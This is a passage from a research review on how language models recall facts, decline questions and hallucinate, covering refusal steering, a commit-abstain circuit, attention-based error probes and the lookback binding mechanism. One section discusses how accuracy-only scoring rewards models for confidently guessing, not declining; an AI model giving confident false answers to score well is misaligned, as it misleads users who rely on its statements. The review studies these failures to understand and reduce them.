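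Kazei trained a linear classifier on the vector at the final position, before the model had written anything, to predict whether a response would be a refusal or a wrong answer. This classifier beat the best one that used only the question by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma. The 2.2-point difference for Llama was within the noise. So in Qwen and Gemma, the vector holds information about whether the model will refuse that the simpler question-only classifiers couldn't get from the wording.

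In a steering experiment, Kazei added the classifier's direction once to Qwen's vector at the last token of the prompt, then let the model continue. The push away from refusal was about 0.3 times the vector's average length, and the push toward refusal was about 0.9 times. The table shows the results for 30 questions of each type.

| Original response | Measured after the push | Away from refusal | No push | Toward refusal |
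|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens like a refusal | 3% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong | Is a refusal | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Is a refusal | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Is correct | 100% | 100% | 57% |

Pushing toward refusal nearly always changed the opening words, typically to a phrase such as "As of", but most of these responses still gave an answer. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by forcing the opening words without changing any vector. Pushing the other way turned 53% of the refusals into wrong answers and almost none into right ones. Pushing equally far in random directions left the results unchanged. So this direction controls how a response begins but has little effect on whether the model has the fact.

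Kazei also searched Qwen's sparse autoencoder latents and found several that mark refusals but none that marks confabulation in general. From this and the pattern of refusals, Kazei concludes that Qwen works in the opposite way to Claude, attempting an answer by default and refusing when triggered by a cue such as a recent date.

The behaviour fits this conclusion, but the evidence about the mechanism is weaker. The autoencoder came from the base version of Qwen and captured only about half of the variation in its vectors, so it may have missed a relevant latent. Kazei places Llama with Claude because Llama declines so often, but a model that attempts answers by default could also decline nearly every question about a recent year. Researchers could settle this by suppressing recognition of familiar names in Qwen and Llama, which should increase refusals in a model that declines by default.

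Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or declines by default. Llama 3's developers describe a stage in which they found questions that the model confidently got wrong and trained it to decline them. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. This explanation is plausible, but Kazei did not isolate the effect of post-training, and the models also differ in their training text and architecture. Doubling the size of the Qwen model hardly changed how well its vectors predicted correct answers, so size probably doesn't explain why the model families differ on that measure.

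### Refusal as a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that influence whether a model answers or declines. They tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Some questions were unanswerable because they had no definite answer, the accompanying passage didn't contain the answer, or a document needed for the reasoning was missing.

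At the final position, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin a refusal:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{decline}}$$

If this margin is zero or more, the model favours answering. Its sign agreed with the model's full response 97.6% of the time.

The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so information about unanswerability reaches the prediction. But the margin still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the 9-billion-parameter Qwen to 41% in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

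Nguyen and colleagues used direct logit attribution to split the margin into one contribution per attention head and MLP. To find out which contributions matter, they gave each component a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training twice, once pushing every gate toward 1 and once pushing every gate toward 0. Most gates moved in whichever direction they were pushed. The other components make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components. About a quarter of the circuit's components are MLPs.

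Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. Support for answering builds through about the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ends up declining. In those cases, the margin falls sharply only in the remaining layers. The researchers conclude that models often answer unanswerable questions because the correction comes late and is too weak.

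They tested the labels by multiplying the components' outputs by up to three. The table gives averages over the models.

| | Declines an answerable question | Answers an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

These results fit the labels, but the results of another test don't. If the labels are right, removing the commitment-promoting components should make a model decline more often. Instead, removing them flipped 31.7% of cases from declining to answering and only 3.4% from answering to declining.

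How the gates are trained may explain this. A gate stays open if its component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whichever way the component pushes. Suppose a component adds −1 on answerable questions and −5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes toward declining on both, so removing it would make the model answer more often, yet the method would label it commitment-promoting. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect the difference between question types, not the direction of the push. The circuit is therefore better evidence of which components matter than of what each one does.

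The circuit's components carry information that the model doesn't use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components' contributions to decide when to answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin. It also cut wrongly declined questions from 32% to 13%. Classifiers trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit averaged about 69%.

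In these models, as in Claude, two influences compete and the wrong one can prevail. Refusal is the default in Claude, whereas in these models it looks like a later correction. But the studies measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into direct contributions, which would miss an early feature that acts by inhibiting a later one, as the known-entity features do in Claude. They also used questions with no definite answer or with a document missing. Unlike the question about Batkin, these can contain many familiar names, so recognition might turn off a default refusal there as well, though nobody has shown that this happens in their models.

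### Training rewards a lucky guess

These circuits don't explain why developers end up with models that answer so readily. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way tests are scored is a large part of the reason. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and gets zero for saying "I don't know", and guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

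"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but a refusal could still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing a falsehood. If developers select and train models to do well on such tests, they will tend to favour models that guess.

A model may give a wrong answer even when asked to answer only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues included that request when they asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

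Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then earn an average of

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 9 = -6$$

points, so the model does better by declining. In general, answering pays only if the chance of being right is greater than $t$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version published in *Nature*, again blame both next-word prediction and tests that score only accuracy.

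The incentive account and the circuit accounts are compatible because they explain different things. Scoring affects which behaviour training favours, and training changes the weights that make up the circuits. If training rewards lucky guesses, it might produce a model in which weak recognition can turn off a refusal, as in the Karpathy example. We need more than the incentives to explain why Claude guessed for Karpathy and declined for Batson, but the circuit doesn't explain on its own why post-training left the refusal so easy to turn off.

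This link between the accounts is still a conjecture. The 2025 paper supports the incentive argument with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. One could test the link directly by training copies of one base model under different scoring rules, then comparing how often they decline and how strongly recognition inhibits refusal.

### How often do models decline what they don't know?

A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of this ability, because a model can raise it by declining more questions of every kind. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose the Refusal Index, which measures whether a model declines the right questions:

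$$\text{Refusal Index} = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\mathrm{Rank}(r_i),\ \mathrm{Rank}(w_i)\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability that the model declines question $i$, and $w_i$ is the probability that it would get the question wrong. Suppose two models each decline 30 of 100 questions and would each get 30 wrong if they had to answer all of them. The index should be close to 1 if a model declines exactly the 30 it would get wrong, and close to 0 if it declines 30 at random, although the refusal rate is the same.

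Pan and colleagues estimate the index by running each model once with the option to decline, then making it answer the questions it declined. They can't measure a probability from a single response, so they infer the correlation from the numbers of refusals and errors, using a statistical model based on the normal distribution.

They tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. Prompts that encouraged more or less caution changed refusal rates a lot but left the index fairly stable, so a cautious prompt did little to help models pick the right questions to decline. Accuracy explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The model's family was a better predictor, and the two Claude models scored highest. On questions about Wikipedia facts asked without a passage, five open models averaged 0.48, well short of 1.

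More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates models. Its AA-Omniscience index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining. On the company's leaderboard in autumn 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and an index of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than declining about two thirds of the time.

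Some of those wrong answers may still have been reasonable guesses. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a one-point penalty for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, so answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right can also mislead, because a model can get a low share by declining almost everything. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the best model by this measure, at 1%. The index avoids this problem because a model that always declines scores zero. Gemini 4 Carbon led the newer ranking with an index of 54 and an accuracy of at most 66%, so it answered at most about 12% of the questions wrongly, roughly half the share for Claude Fable 5.1.

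## Does a false answer show up as weak attention to the subject?

A false answer often reads just like a true one, so researchers have looked for signs of error inside the model. In the three-step account, heads at the final position get the attribute by attending to the subject, so weak attention to the subject might mean that the model is guessing. Heads in Gemma 2 do attend less to names the model doesn't recognise than to names it does, but that finding doesn't compare true answers with false ones or involve the lookback ratio.

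### A question as a set of constraints

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly in *Attention Satisfies*. They treat a question as a set of constraints, each made up of some tokens in the prompt and a test that a correct answer must pass. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. The question about Beats Music has one constraint, and its tokens are those of the subject.

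They hypothesize that a model is more likely to satisfy a constraint when it attends more strongly to the constraint's tokens. When a constraint has several tokens, they use the one that gets the most attention. This is often the last token, but in "Kelly Oubre Jr." the final position attends mainly to "Oubre" and hardly at all to "Jr."

They first asked three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, for the birth years of basketball players. For each question, they measured how much the attention heads carried from the player's name to the final position. The more the heads carried, the more accurate the answers were. When a smaller model failed, a larger one tended to succeed if it attended relatively strongly to the name.

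To predict individual errors, they trained a logistic regression called SAT Probe on the attention weights alone:

$$P(\text{constraint satisfied}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\,A_{\ell,h}\Big)$$

$A_{\ell,h}$ is the attention weight from the final position to the constraint in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. Training sets the coefficients $w_{\ell,h}$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The probe has one coefficient per head, or 1,024 in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest.

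Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on ten datasets with more than 40,000 prompts. The table gives the probe's AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter model on the seven datasets with a single constraint. "Confidence" is the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and "popularity" is the number of site links on the subject's Wikidata page, which they had for only four datasets.

| Question | Attention probe | Confidence | Popularity |
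|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Founding year of a football team | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Director of a film | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Performer of a song | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | – |
| Citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | – |
| Location of a headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |

Attention to a few tokens predicts errors about as well as the model's confidence does, though which is better depends on the question. The two signals are wrong in different cases, and a probe that uses both usually does best.

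Attention has an advantage over confidence when a question has several constraints, because confidence is a single number for the whole answer. When asked for a word that starts with one given letter and ends with another, the largest model got the first letter right 85% of the time and the last letter 32% of the time. The probe predicted whether each letter would be right, with an AUROC of 0.88 for the first and 0.75 for the last. In the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers were nearly as informative as those from all layers on most datasets, so a system could stop halfway through the layers when an error is likely.

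### What the probe might be detecting

A high AUROC doesn't by itself confirm the hypothesis. The probe can give a head a negative coefficient, so it may learn that strong attention from some heads goes with errors. It could also learn to recognise kinds of names the model tends to get wrong. This might help explain the surprisingly high score of 0.98 on mother tongues, though that is speculation. The simpler result that accuracy rises with the total amount carried from the name is better evidence for the hypothesis.

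Popularity could plausibly explain both weak attention and false answers, since models know more about famous people and may also attend more to their names. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's popularity from attention weights alone, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. For football teams, the largest model's attention predicted errors hardly better than the number of site links, a measure of popularity. But for film directors, attention did much better than popularity (0.73 against 0.55), so the probe can't be measuring only popularity.

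The attention pattern that helps predict a false answer also differs between relations. For the largest model, replacing separate probes for each relation with one probe trained on all seven lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.69 on songs and from 0.77 to 0.71 on football teams.

They noticed, too, that the model sometimes attends to the constraint and still gets the answer wrong.

### Associated and detached hallucinations

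Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that strong attention to the subject accompanies a class of false answers they call associated hallucinations. In these, the model retrieves something it learned about the subject, but it is the wrong thing. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago" in the training text.

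Suppose the model knows nothing about Brenda Johnston but completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". The city is a guess that depends little on her name. Cheang and colleagues call this an unassociated hallucination. A shorter term is "detached".

To sort errors into these two kinds, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the probabilities changed more for a wrong answer than for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated, and otherwise as detached. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 detached ones.

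They also measured how much information the heads carry from the subject to the final position in each layer:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \sum_{k}\sum_{h} A^{\ell,h}_{T,s_k}\,\big(\mathbf{x}^{\ell-1}_{s_k} W_V^{\ell,h}\big)\,W_O^{\ell,h}$$

Here $A^{\ell,h}_{T,s_k}$ is the attention weight from the final position $T$ to subject token $s_k$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The vector $\mathbf{x}^{\ell-1}_{s_k}$ is the head's input at that token, and $W_V^{\ell,h}$ and $W_O^{\ell,h}$ are the head's value and output matrices. The sum covers all subject tokens and all heads in the layer. The norm, or length, of $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ is the size of the subject's contribution.

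In the middle layers of Llama 3, this contribution was large for correct answers and about as large for associated hallucinations, but consistently smaller for detached hallucinations.

This result is possible because vectors of the same length can point in different directions. If the contribution had just two numbers, the first supporting "Honolulu" and the second supporting "Chicago", then (4, 3) and (3, 4) would both have length 5, but the first would favour the true answer and the second the false one. A detached guess might have a contribution of (0.4, 0.3), with length 0.5.

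This evidence is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues used attention blocking to define the two kinds of error, so they would expect to find a larger contribution for the associated kind, as they acknowledge. They also set the threshold between the two kinds at the average correct answer's dependence on the subject. Every associated hallucination therefore exceeds that average by definition, and a "detached" error can still depend on the subject quite a lot.

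They offer two other tests as independent support. In one, they corrupted the subject's vectors instead of blocking attention to them. This again affected correct answers and associated hallucinations much more than detached hallucinations, but the test isn't very independent, because the subject's vectors influence the final position mainly through attention. In the other, they compared the lengths of the subject's own vectors, which don't involve the final position. The lengths were nearly the same for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but the vectors for detached hallucinations were about 5% shorter in layers 10 to 15. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that the model has learned less about those subjects.

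### Was the attribute missing, or did the model pick the wrong one?

A model could give a false answer because its early layers never added the attribute to the subject's representation, or because its later layers selected something else. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these cases in *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*. In one example, a model should have named Australia as the country of the company Orica, but produced the irrelevant word "January". In another, it was asked for a twin city of Toulouse and answered "Paris" instead of a correct answer such as Bologna or Atlanta. The model seems to have recalled little about Orica, whereas for Toulouse it recalled a strongly related city that doesn't answer the question.

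They adapted the causal tracing method of Meng and colleagues to wrong answers. For each error, they measured the model's preference for the wrong answer over the right one:

$$y = \log\frac{P(\text{wrong answer})}{P(\text{right answer})}$$

As in the original method, they added noise, then restored one vector at a time, but they kept only the noise that lowered $y$. If restoring a vector raised $y$ again, that vector carried some of the preference for the wrong answer.

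In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the components with the largest effects were lower-layer MLPs at the subject and upper-layer attention heads and MLPs at the final position. Yu and colleagues compared the average effect at the subject in the first half of the layers with the average effect at the final position in the second half. They called an error early-site if the first was greater and late-site otherwise. Of about 6,100 errors, 32% were early-site and 68% were late-site.

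The two groups also differed in other ways. In the first two rows of the table, association means how closely the subject's vector matches the answer's vector before any layer has run.

| | Early-site errors | Late-site errors |
|---|---|---|
| Association between subject and right answer | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association between subject and the model's wrong answer | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Share of noise samples that left the wrong answer ahead | 78% | 51% |

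In late-site errors, the subject is closely tied to the wrong answer, as Toulouse is to Paris. Noise can also move the right answer ahead of the wrong one more easily than in early-site errors, perhaps because the model has already retrieved the right answer and only has to choose it. The researchers also reported that models are less certain when they make early-site errors. That held for Llama-2, but in a later version of the study, the average over three models suggests the opposite.

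The tracing result shows that in early-site errors, early vectors at the subject push the model toward the wrong answer. They could do this even if they also contain the right answer, so the result doesn't quite show that the attribute is missing. Yu and colleagues also traced the effect at the first subject token, although earlier studies had found that the model assembles most facts at the last one. Their rule may therefore miss some early failures for names with several tokens.

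The later version sorts errors with the logit lens instead, which is a more direct way to look for a missing attribute. It attributes 78% of errors to selection in Llama-2, 70% in Pythia and only 33% in GPT-J, so we can't say in general which stage fails more often.

Late-site errors are not the same as associated hallucinations, nor are early-site errors the same as detached ones. The Toulouse and Paris error would probably count as both late-site and associated, but most of Llama-2's errors were late-site, while only 16% of Llama 3's were associated. Much of that gap may come from the different questions used, since the parents and spouses of obscure people are hard to know. The definitions also differ, because a detached error depends relatively little on the subject, while an early-site error can depend on it heavily if the subject's early vectors push the model toward the wrong answer.

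Yu and colleagues also tried to repair both stages. They fine-tuned the models so that the MLPs supported the right answer more and the attention heads supported the wrong one less. On reworded versions of questions that Llama-2 had got wrong, this raised accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also preserved 95.5% of the answers that had been right before, compared with 82.3%. The training targeted both stages at once, so these figures don't show which repair helped more.

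### Training on new facts weakens attention to names

So far, weak attention has been associated with subjects the model knows little about. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning can also weaken attention to people the model does know.

To control which facts the model had learned, the experiment used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on the biographies of 2,000 of them, and the other 1,000 were kept unknown. The model was then fine-tuned to answer questions about some of the people. The baseline version was fine-tuned only on questions about known people. In each of four other versions, the questions about one attribute were about unknown people instead.

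They then tested every version on known people left out of fine-tuning. For birth years, accuracy was 55% in the baseline and 25% in the version that had learned new birth years. On average, accuracy fell by more than half for the attribute with new facts, but only slightly for the others. Accuracy on real-world questions from Wikidata also fell, from 20% to between 14% and 18%.

A few new facts can greatly reduce accuracy if they are the only examples of their type. When Dang and colleagues mixed new facts of one type, such as birth years, with known ones, accuracy declined gradually at first, but it dropped sharply with even a few new facts once they removed the known ones.

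Attention to the person's name changed along with accuracy. The researchers averaged this attention over layers 12 to 24 (of 28), at the point where the model begins to state the fact. It weakened as they included more new facts, and it fell faster when no known facts of the same type remained.

One possible reason is that an unknown name helps little in predicting an answer. If training never rewards the model for reading the name, the model may learn to rely on the wording of the question. This would also explain how the errors spread. After the model learned new facts in one reasoning task, its accuracy on similarly worded tasks fell by 17% to 19%, whether or not they had the same meaning. On differently worded tasks, it fell by only 6% to 7%, even if the meaning was the same.

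Larger models also lose accuracy on the attribute with new facts. Accuracy fell by about 50% in Llama-3.2-1B, 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, relative to each model's baseline.

### Does weak attention cause the errors?

Dang and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers. The model then made fewer errors, both about the attribute with new facts and about the real world, which suggests that changes in attention contribute to the damage.

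But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to names fell further than without it, so attention to the name can't be the whole explanation. The penalty applies to the outputs of attention, which depend on what the heads copy as well as on which tokens they attend to. It may have helped by preserving what they copy.

The researchers think the extra fall in attention occurred because training on known facts normally strengthens attention to names, and the penalty prevents this. When they applied the penalty to the baseline, which had learned no new facts, attention to names fell by 9.2% and accuracy by 3.7%.

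This led them to KnownPatch, a simple change in training order. They trained on only new facts at first and saved a small number of known facts for the end. For comparison, they trained another model on the same examples in random order. When known facts made up 20% of the data, KnownPatch came close to the baseline on questions about the invented people and slightly exceeded it on real-world questions. It also restored much of the attention to names. Even with 5% known facts, it did substantially better than the random order.

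KnownPatch also helped with an attribute that the known examples at the end didn't cover. The people in the test never appeared in fine-tuning, so the model couldn't have relearned the facts about them. Those facts must have stayed in its weights while it lost some of its ability to use them. Weak attention to a subject therefore doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact.

The training order causes the improvement, because the two models learned from the same examples. But the order changes both attention and accuracy, so the comparison can't establish that one causes the other. A more direct test would be to raise the attention weights on the name while a model damaged by new facts is running, without changing anything else. If weak attention causes the errors, this should restore the answers about known people but not help with unknown people, since there would be nothing to retrieve.

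The other studies more clearly do not show that weak attention to the subject causes errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a correlation and suggest manipulating attention as future work. Cheang and colleagues do intervene, but they show that some false answers depend on attention to the subject, which is nearly the opposite.

### Which errors can attention flag?

SAT Probe's scores are useful for deciding which answers to check, even if they don't measure the cause of errors. In the largest Llama-2 model, 73% of the answers about basketball players were wrong in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with 6% in the highest-scoring fifth. However, more than a quarter of the answers in the lowest-scoring fifth were correct.

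How well this works depends on the kind of error. Cheang and colleagues trained several detectors to separate correct answers from either associated or detached hallucinations. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Detached hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Vector at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
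| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Attention to the subject is a good signal of detached hallucinations but does little better than chance on associated ones. The other signals have the same weakness, so the problem isn't specific to attention. When a model answers "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace, it is retrieving a real association, and its internal state looks much as it does when it retrieves a true fact.

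This result is compatible with SAT Probe's good scores. Suppose a detector had an AUROC of 0.92 on detached errors and 0.58 on associated ones. Only 16% of Llama 3's errors were associated, so the detector's overall AUROC on them would be about 0.87. A detector can therefore have a good overall score even if it does little better than chance on one kind of error.

Associated hallucinations make up a larger share of the errors about popular people. For the least popular people, 94% of Llama 3's answers were detached hallucinations and 1% were associated. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated hallucinations made up almost 30% of the errors. If users ask mostly about well-known subjects, checking for weak attention will miss a larger share of the false answers.

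Training a model to decline questions has the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to decline questions that had led to detached hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced detached hallucinations but only 28% of those that had produced associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it treated associated errors and correct answers almost alike. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model declined only 33% of new cases of that kind.

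Weak attention to the subject is therefore a reasonable warning that the model is guessing about someone obscure. It may also be a sign that fine-tuning has damaged retrieval, although nobody in these studies built a detector for that. It can't reliably catch false answers that the model strongly associates with the subject. For those, Cheang and colleagues recommend checking the answer against outside information, such as a document that states the fact.

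## How does a model look up a fact stated earlier in the text?

When the prompt states a fact, the model still has to find it in the text. Suppose a story says that Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. If we ask what is in Carla's cup, an attention head that just copied a drink from the story would be right half the time. To do better, the model has to associate each drink with the right person and container, which researchers call binding.

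Prakash and colleagues found that some models retrieve bound facts with what they call the lookback mechanism. The term is used here in their specific sense, which is narrower than attending to earlier text in general.

### Pointers, addresses and payloads

The mechanism works a little like a cloakroom. An attendant pins half of a numbered ticket to a coat and gives the owner the other half. The owner's half is enough to find the coat later, even though it doesn't describe the coat.

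A language model can look up an earlier fact using a reference, which is information that identifies part of the text. Attention copies the reference to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, is stored with the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. An attention head at the later token makes its query from the pointer and the earlier token's key from the address. Because both come from the same reference, they match, and the head attends to the earlier token. The head's value and output matrices then carry the payload to the later token. The pointer and the address don't have to be identical, as long as they produce a high score after the head's query and key matrices transform them.

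Prakash and colleagues suggest that training might produce such a mechanism because the model processes the story without access to the question that follows. It can't work out the answer to every possible question in advance, but it can store useful information with an address and retrieve it later if needed.

A lookback takes its payload from the text, whereas attribute extraction draws on the model's weights. A lookback can therefore work for combinations of people and drinks that were not in the model's training data.

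The lookback mechanism also resembles an induction head, a kind of attention head that continues repeated text. If "Beats Music" appears early in a prompt and "Beats" appears again later, an induction head can predict "Music". An earlier head has stored at "Music" the information that the previous token was "Beats", so at the second "Beats" the induction head attends to "Music" and copies it. The induction head makes its query from the repeated word, whereas in a lookback the model first has to copy the reference to the later token, which may be a different word. In Prakash and colleagues' prompts, the final token is the colon after "Answer". An induction head there would attend to the words that followed earlier colons, such as "Bob" and "What", none of which are drinks.

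### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that a model marks the parts of each fact with a shared binding ID. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, describe these IDs as vectors that the model adds to its information about each word. In simplified form,

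$$x_{\text{Carla}} = \text{Carla} + \text{ID}_2, \qquad x_{\text{coffee}} = \text{coffee} + \text{ID}_2$$

while "Bob" and "beer" both carry $\text{ID}_1$. To find Carla's drink, the model looks for the drink with the same ID as Carla. The ID itself contains nothing about Carla or coffee, so the model can use the same few IDs in any story.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that these IDs mainly encode order. A small set of directions in the model's vectors holds an ordering ID, which marks an entity as first, second or third in the text. Editing the vectors along these directions can change which attribute the model assigns to an entity. Dai and colleagues did not identify what creates the ordering IDs or which circuit uses them. The lookback mechanism is a proposal for how the model uses them.

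### One story from start to finish

Suppose a model is asked, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" Prakash and colleagues' account of how it answers begins with ordering IDs, which number the words of each type. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.

Attention then copies the character and object IDs to the drink tokens. The vector at "coffee" now holds the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". The vector at "beer" holds the address "first character, first object" and the payload "first drink".

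When the model reaches the question, the tokens "Carla" and "cup" receive the same IDs as in the story. Attention carries these IDs to the final position, where they form the pointer "second character, second object". This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so an attention head copies the payload, "second drink", to the final position. Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback. The final position now encodes which drink is correct, but not yet the word "coffee".

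The answer lookback fetches the word. "Second drink", the payload in the previous step, is now the pointer. The vector at "coffee" holds its own ordering ID, which is the address, and the word itself, which is the payload. A head at the final position attends to "coffee" and copies the word to that position, so the model answers "coffee".

In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, the tests located the steps as follows:

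| Layers | Tokens | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs, the references |
| 33–38 | Drinks in the story | Addresses and payloads for the binding lookback |
| 34–52 | Final position | Ordering ID of the right drink, the pointer for the answer lookback |
| 56 onwards | Final position | The word for the drink |

The model therefore fetches the answer between layers 52 and 56.

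The account is less complete when the right answer is "unknown". Bob hasn't seen Carla fill the cup, so the prompt's instructions require "unknown" when we ask what he believes it contains. The pointer is now "first character, second object", which matches one of the two IDs in each drink's address. Suppose, for illustration, that each matching ID adds 4 to a head's score. For Carla and the cup, the score is 8 at "coffee" and 0 at "beer", and softmax puts almost all the attention on "coffee". For Bob and the cup, both scores are 4, so the head attends equally to both drinks. Some other component would have to turn this even split into "unknown".

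Prakash and colleagues' pseudocode for the mechanism has no step for this case. But they found that changing the ordering ID of the character in the question could change the answer from "unknown" to a drink, so the IDs must affect whether the model answers "unknown".

### Why "beer" is the telling answer

Prakash and colleagues built a dataset called CausalToM to test the account. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe.) Each story has two characters, two objects and two contents, drawn at random from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. They could therefore change one element of a story without changing the rest, which is hard with more natural stories.

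They studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. These models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, both with and without sentences about who could see whom. Many other models did not; Gemma-3-27B, for example, got 53% right without such sentences and 39% with them. The patching tests used 80 samples that the model answered correctly.

In the most informative test, the original run uses the story about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee, and the answer is "coffee". In a second run, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, so the answer is now "tea". Prakash and colleagues took the vector at the final position in the second run and inserted it into the original run, one layer at a time.

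Patching at layer 56 or later made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector evidently contains the word by then. But when a layer between 34 and 52 was patched, the model answered "beer", which isn't the answer in either run.

The answer "beer" makes sense if the patched vector contained a pointer to the first drink. The first drink is tea in the second run and beer in the original, so the model appears to have followed the pointer from one story to the corresponding place in the other. If the vector had contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea", and if it had contained nothing relevant, the answer should have stayed "coffee".

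Because the story has only two drinks, a patch that merely damaged the original information might also make the model say "beer" instead of "coffee". But Prakash and colleagues got the same effect when they replaced only a small set of directions in the vector, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. They also found the same mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B with three characters, objects and drinks, where ruling out one drink still leaves two possible answers.

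The experiment on the binding lookback used the original story and a version with its two sentences in the opposite order. It replaced the vector at "beer" with the one from "beer" in the reordered story, and did the same for "coffee". This kept the words the same but switched their ordering information. In layers 33 to 38, the replacement made the model answer with the other drink, as we would expect if the drink tokens hold the addresses and payloads.

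Two more tests show that the pointer and the address come from the same reference. Prakash and colleagues switched the ordering IDs at the characters and objects in the story. When they held the drink tokens fixed, only the pointer changed, so it matched the wrong address and the model gave the wrong drink. When they let the drink tokens change too, the pointer and addresses changed together and the model kept its original answer.

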